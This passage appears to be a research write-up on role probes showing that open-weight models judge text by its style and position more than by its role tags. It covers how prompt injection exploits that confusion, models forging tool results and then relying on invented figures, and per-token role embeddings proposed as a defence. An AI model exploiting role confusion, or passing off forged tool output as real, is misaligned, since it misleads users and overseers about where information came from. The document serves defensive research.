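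The probes were trained only on web text, but they also worked on a real conversation. In a two-turn exchange about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. The reasoning still scored 83% after Ye and colleagues removed all the tags. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. These results come from a single conversation, but they show that reasoning-style text can score as reasoning whatever its label.

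The cues can be as small as a missing space. In the gpt-oss format, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so a first word such as "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from "The" in the middle of a line. The token without the space strongly raises CoTness by itself, while the token with the space doesn't.

In a larger test with 200 conversations and four models, Ye and colleagues kept the users' messages, had each model write its own replies, and then moved everything into tool tags. If the tags determined the role, Toolness would be close to 100%.

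| Model | User text in user tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Userness | User text in tool tags: Toolness | Assistant text in tool tags: Assistantness | Assistant text in tool tags: Toolness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

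Changing the tag from user to tool lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The assistant figures are more relevant to forged results, because text in the model's own voice scored as the assistant's even inside a genuine tool message. Prose that the same model wrote and a tool returned, such as a subagent's report, might therefore register as the model's own words.

Elsewhere in the paper, commands embedded in web pages returned by a tool also had low Toolness, averaging 32.5%, compared with 51.1% Userness. Plain-text labels can shift the scores too. Among 212 ways of framing the same request, wrapping it in Mistral's tool-result tags, written as ordinary text, gave one of the five lowest Userness scores. The researchers don't report that version's Toolness, but the ranking suggests that a spelled-out result tag may affect how a model represents the text inside it.

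Ye and colleagues also showed that attackers can exploit this confusion, and that an attack is more likely to succeed when its text scores higher as the role it imitates.

For system messages, position mattered more than style. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into the text. That message scored about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. This part of the study covered only gpt-oss-20b.

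Anthropic describes a comparable effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool result, because training has taught them to distrust instructions in tool results. The harness wrote the message and gave it the correct role label, but the message's position seems to outweigh the label, and the model treats the message as text from a tool.

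### How much the probes establish

A model could still be keeping track of the tags despite these scores. The tags remain in the sequence, where later layers can attend to them, and the model could represent them separately in a way this probe doesn't measure. The probe learned one direction for each role from neutral text in which only the tag varied. On real messages, style also moves the hidden state along that direction, so the score combines the effects of tag and style.

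To test for this, researchers could train a second probe on user-style, assistant-style and tool-style text in every kind of tag, with the goal of identifying the tag regardless of style. If the probe succeeded, the information would be available inside the model, but researchers would still need to find out whether the model uses it.

Ye and colleagues have evidence that the scores are related to behavior. In 160 conversations where the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, they used the balance of Systemness and Userness to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens. The scores still leave much of the behavior unexplained. The researchers changed the scores by rewording the text, which can affect a model in other ways. Altering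 the hidden states directly, with the text unchanged, would be a stronger test of cause.

All four models are open-weight and have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to Claude or GPT-6 Astra. One later paper, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), trained role probes on other Qwen and Gemma models and used Systemness as a sign of prompt injection, with AUCs from 0.63 to 0.82. The paper calls this part exploratory, and it covers user messages, not tool results.

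### A model reading its own forged result

None of these experiments tested a model on a tool result it had forged itself. Ye and colleagues put user-style and assistant-style text in tool tags, whereas a result forged in plain text is tool-style text inside an assistant message. If style outweighs the tags there too, the model will represent an invented block of weather data much as it represents a real one. But tool results vary in style. A block of JSON looks very different from the assistant's prose, while "London is sunny with low temperatures" could be a tool result or the assistant's own writing.

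One kind of forgery needs no experiment. A language model's hidden state at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to that point:

h_t = f(x_1, x_2, …, x_t).

If the model writes a complete tool message with genuine reserved tokens, the sequence can be identical to one in which the harness inserted the same result. The hidden states are then also the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, so neither a probe nor the model itself could distinguish the two cases, however well the model was trained.

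When the forgery lacks the genuine markers, the sequences differ and the model has something to detect. A test could work like this:

1. Let an open-weight model call tools with the stop token disabled, and collect the results it invents. Using the model's own forgeries matters because it probably finds them more predictable than real tool output, and that difference could act as a clue.
2. Place each invented result in a tool message, in an assistant message as plain text, and in an assistant message between spelled-out result tags. Keep the wording of the result identical.
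3. Measure the Toolness and Assistantness of the tokens in the result.
4. Let the model continue, and record whether it uses the figure, calls the tool again or points out that no tool has run.
5. In a separate copy of the conversation, ask where the figure came from. Asking in the same conversation might prompt the model to check.

If Toolness stayed high in the assistant message and the model used the figure, the label would have failed. If adding the spelled-out tags raised both Toolness and the use of invented figures, that would be a strong reason to have harnesses remove such tags from the history. A model might also correctly identify the text as its own and still rely on it. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant's tag as a signal for the model to trust its own earlier output and continue from it. Correct attribution would help only if the model also treated its own unsupported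 figures as needing a check.

The behavioral half of the test works through any API that accepts a history written by the developer, so it could include the newest commercial models, but the probes require access to hidden states.

Because models can copy patterns in their history, each conversation in the test should contain only one forged result.

### A role signal on every token

A complete forged message is undetectable because the tokens are the model's only input. Some researchers have proposed a second input that marks the role of every token. Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Instructional Segment Embedding*. A model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Their design adds another learned list for the token's segment, such as system instructions, user instructions, outside data or the model's output:

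input_t = E(token_t) + S(role_t).

The model would then receive a slightly different input for the word "sunny" in a tool result than in an answer. This method marks the role at every position, whereas an ordinary role marker appears once at the start of a message and the model has to carry that information forward to later tokens.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. In two dimensions, (a, b) becomes (−b, a), which is perpendicular to the original because a·(−b) + b·a = 0. The same word therefore starts from clearly different inputs as an instruction and as data. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters. *ASIDE* has only two categories, so adapting it to detect forged results would need a third one for the model's own output.

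Both papers report that models with the signal resisted prompt injection better than comparable models without it. They tested whether a model obeyed instructions in text that it should have treated as data. Recognizing an invented temperature is a different problem, because the temperature contains no instruction. It is also unclear whether the signal would last through a large model's later layers, since Ye and colleagues found that style outweighed the tags from the early layers on. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) addresses this concern by also adding the signal to the layers inside the model. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to compare these designs with ordinary models.

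Such a signal could distinguish a complete forged message from a real one, because the two would have the same tokens but different role inputs. This would depend on how the software assigned roles.

| What the software does | Signal on the forged text |
|---|---|
| Marks every token the model generates as the assistant's | Assistant |
| Works out the role from markers in the sequence | Tool, if the forged message is complete |
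| Takes the role from the field where the harness stored the message | Assistant, if the harness stored it as the assistant's text |
| Copies the whole history into one user message | User |
| Returns the output of a tool that printed the model's own text | Tool |

Working out the role from the markers would be the easiest method to add to existing software, because chat templates already produce those markers, but it would make the signal useless against a complete forgery. For the signal to be reliable, the serving software has to record the source of each token as it arrives, as Hugging Face recommends for reinforcement learning, and then keep that record between requests. If the harness stored the assistant's words correctly, the signal would stay correct even when spelled-out markers turned into reserved tokens on the next request.

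The last row of the table is not an error, since the tool really returned the text.

Even with a correct signal, a model would need suitable training to use it. In ordinary transcripts, text that looks like a tool result always has the tool signal, so the model can rely on the style and ignore the signal without predicting any worse. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on fixed pairs of roles and tasks learned similar shortcuts. A developer would need training examples in which style and signal conflict, such as weather data that looks like a tool result but has the assistant's signal, followed by a real tool call or an admission that no tool had run. The developer would also have to leave the invented data out of the loss, as *FaithEyes* does with deliberately wrong first attempts.

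The signal also acts only after the model has written something, so it doesn't make the model less likely to start forging a result. If the assistant made a false claim in prose, the signal would correctly mark that claim as the assistant's own.
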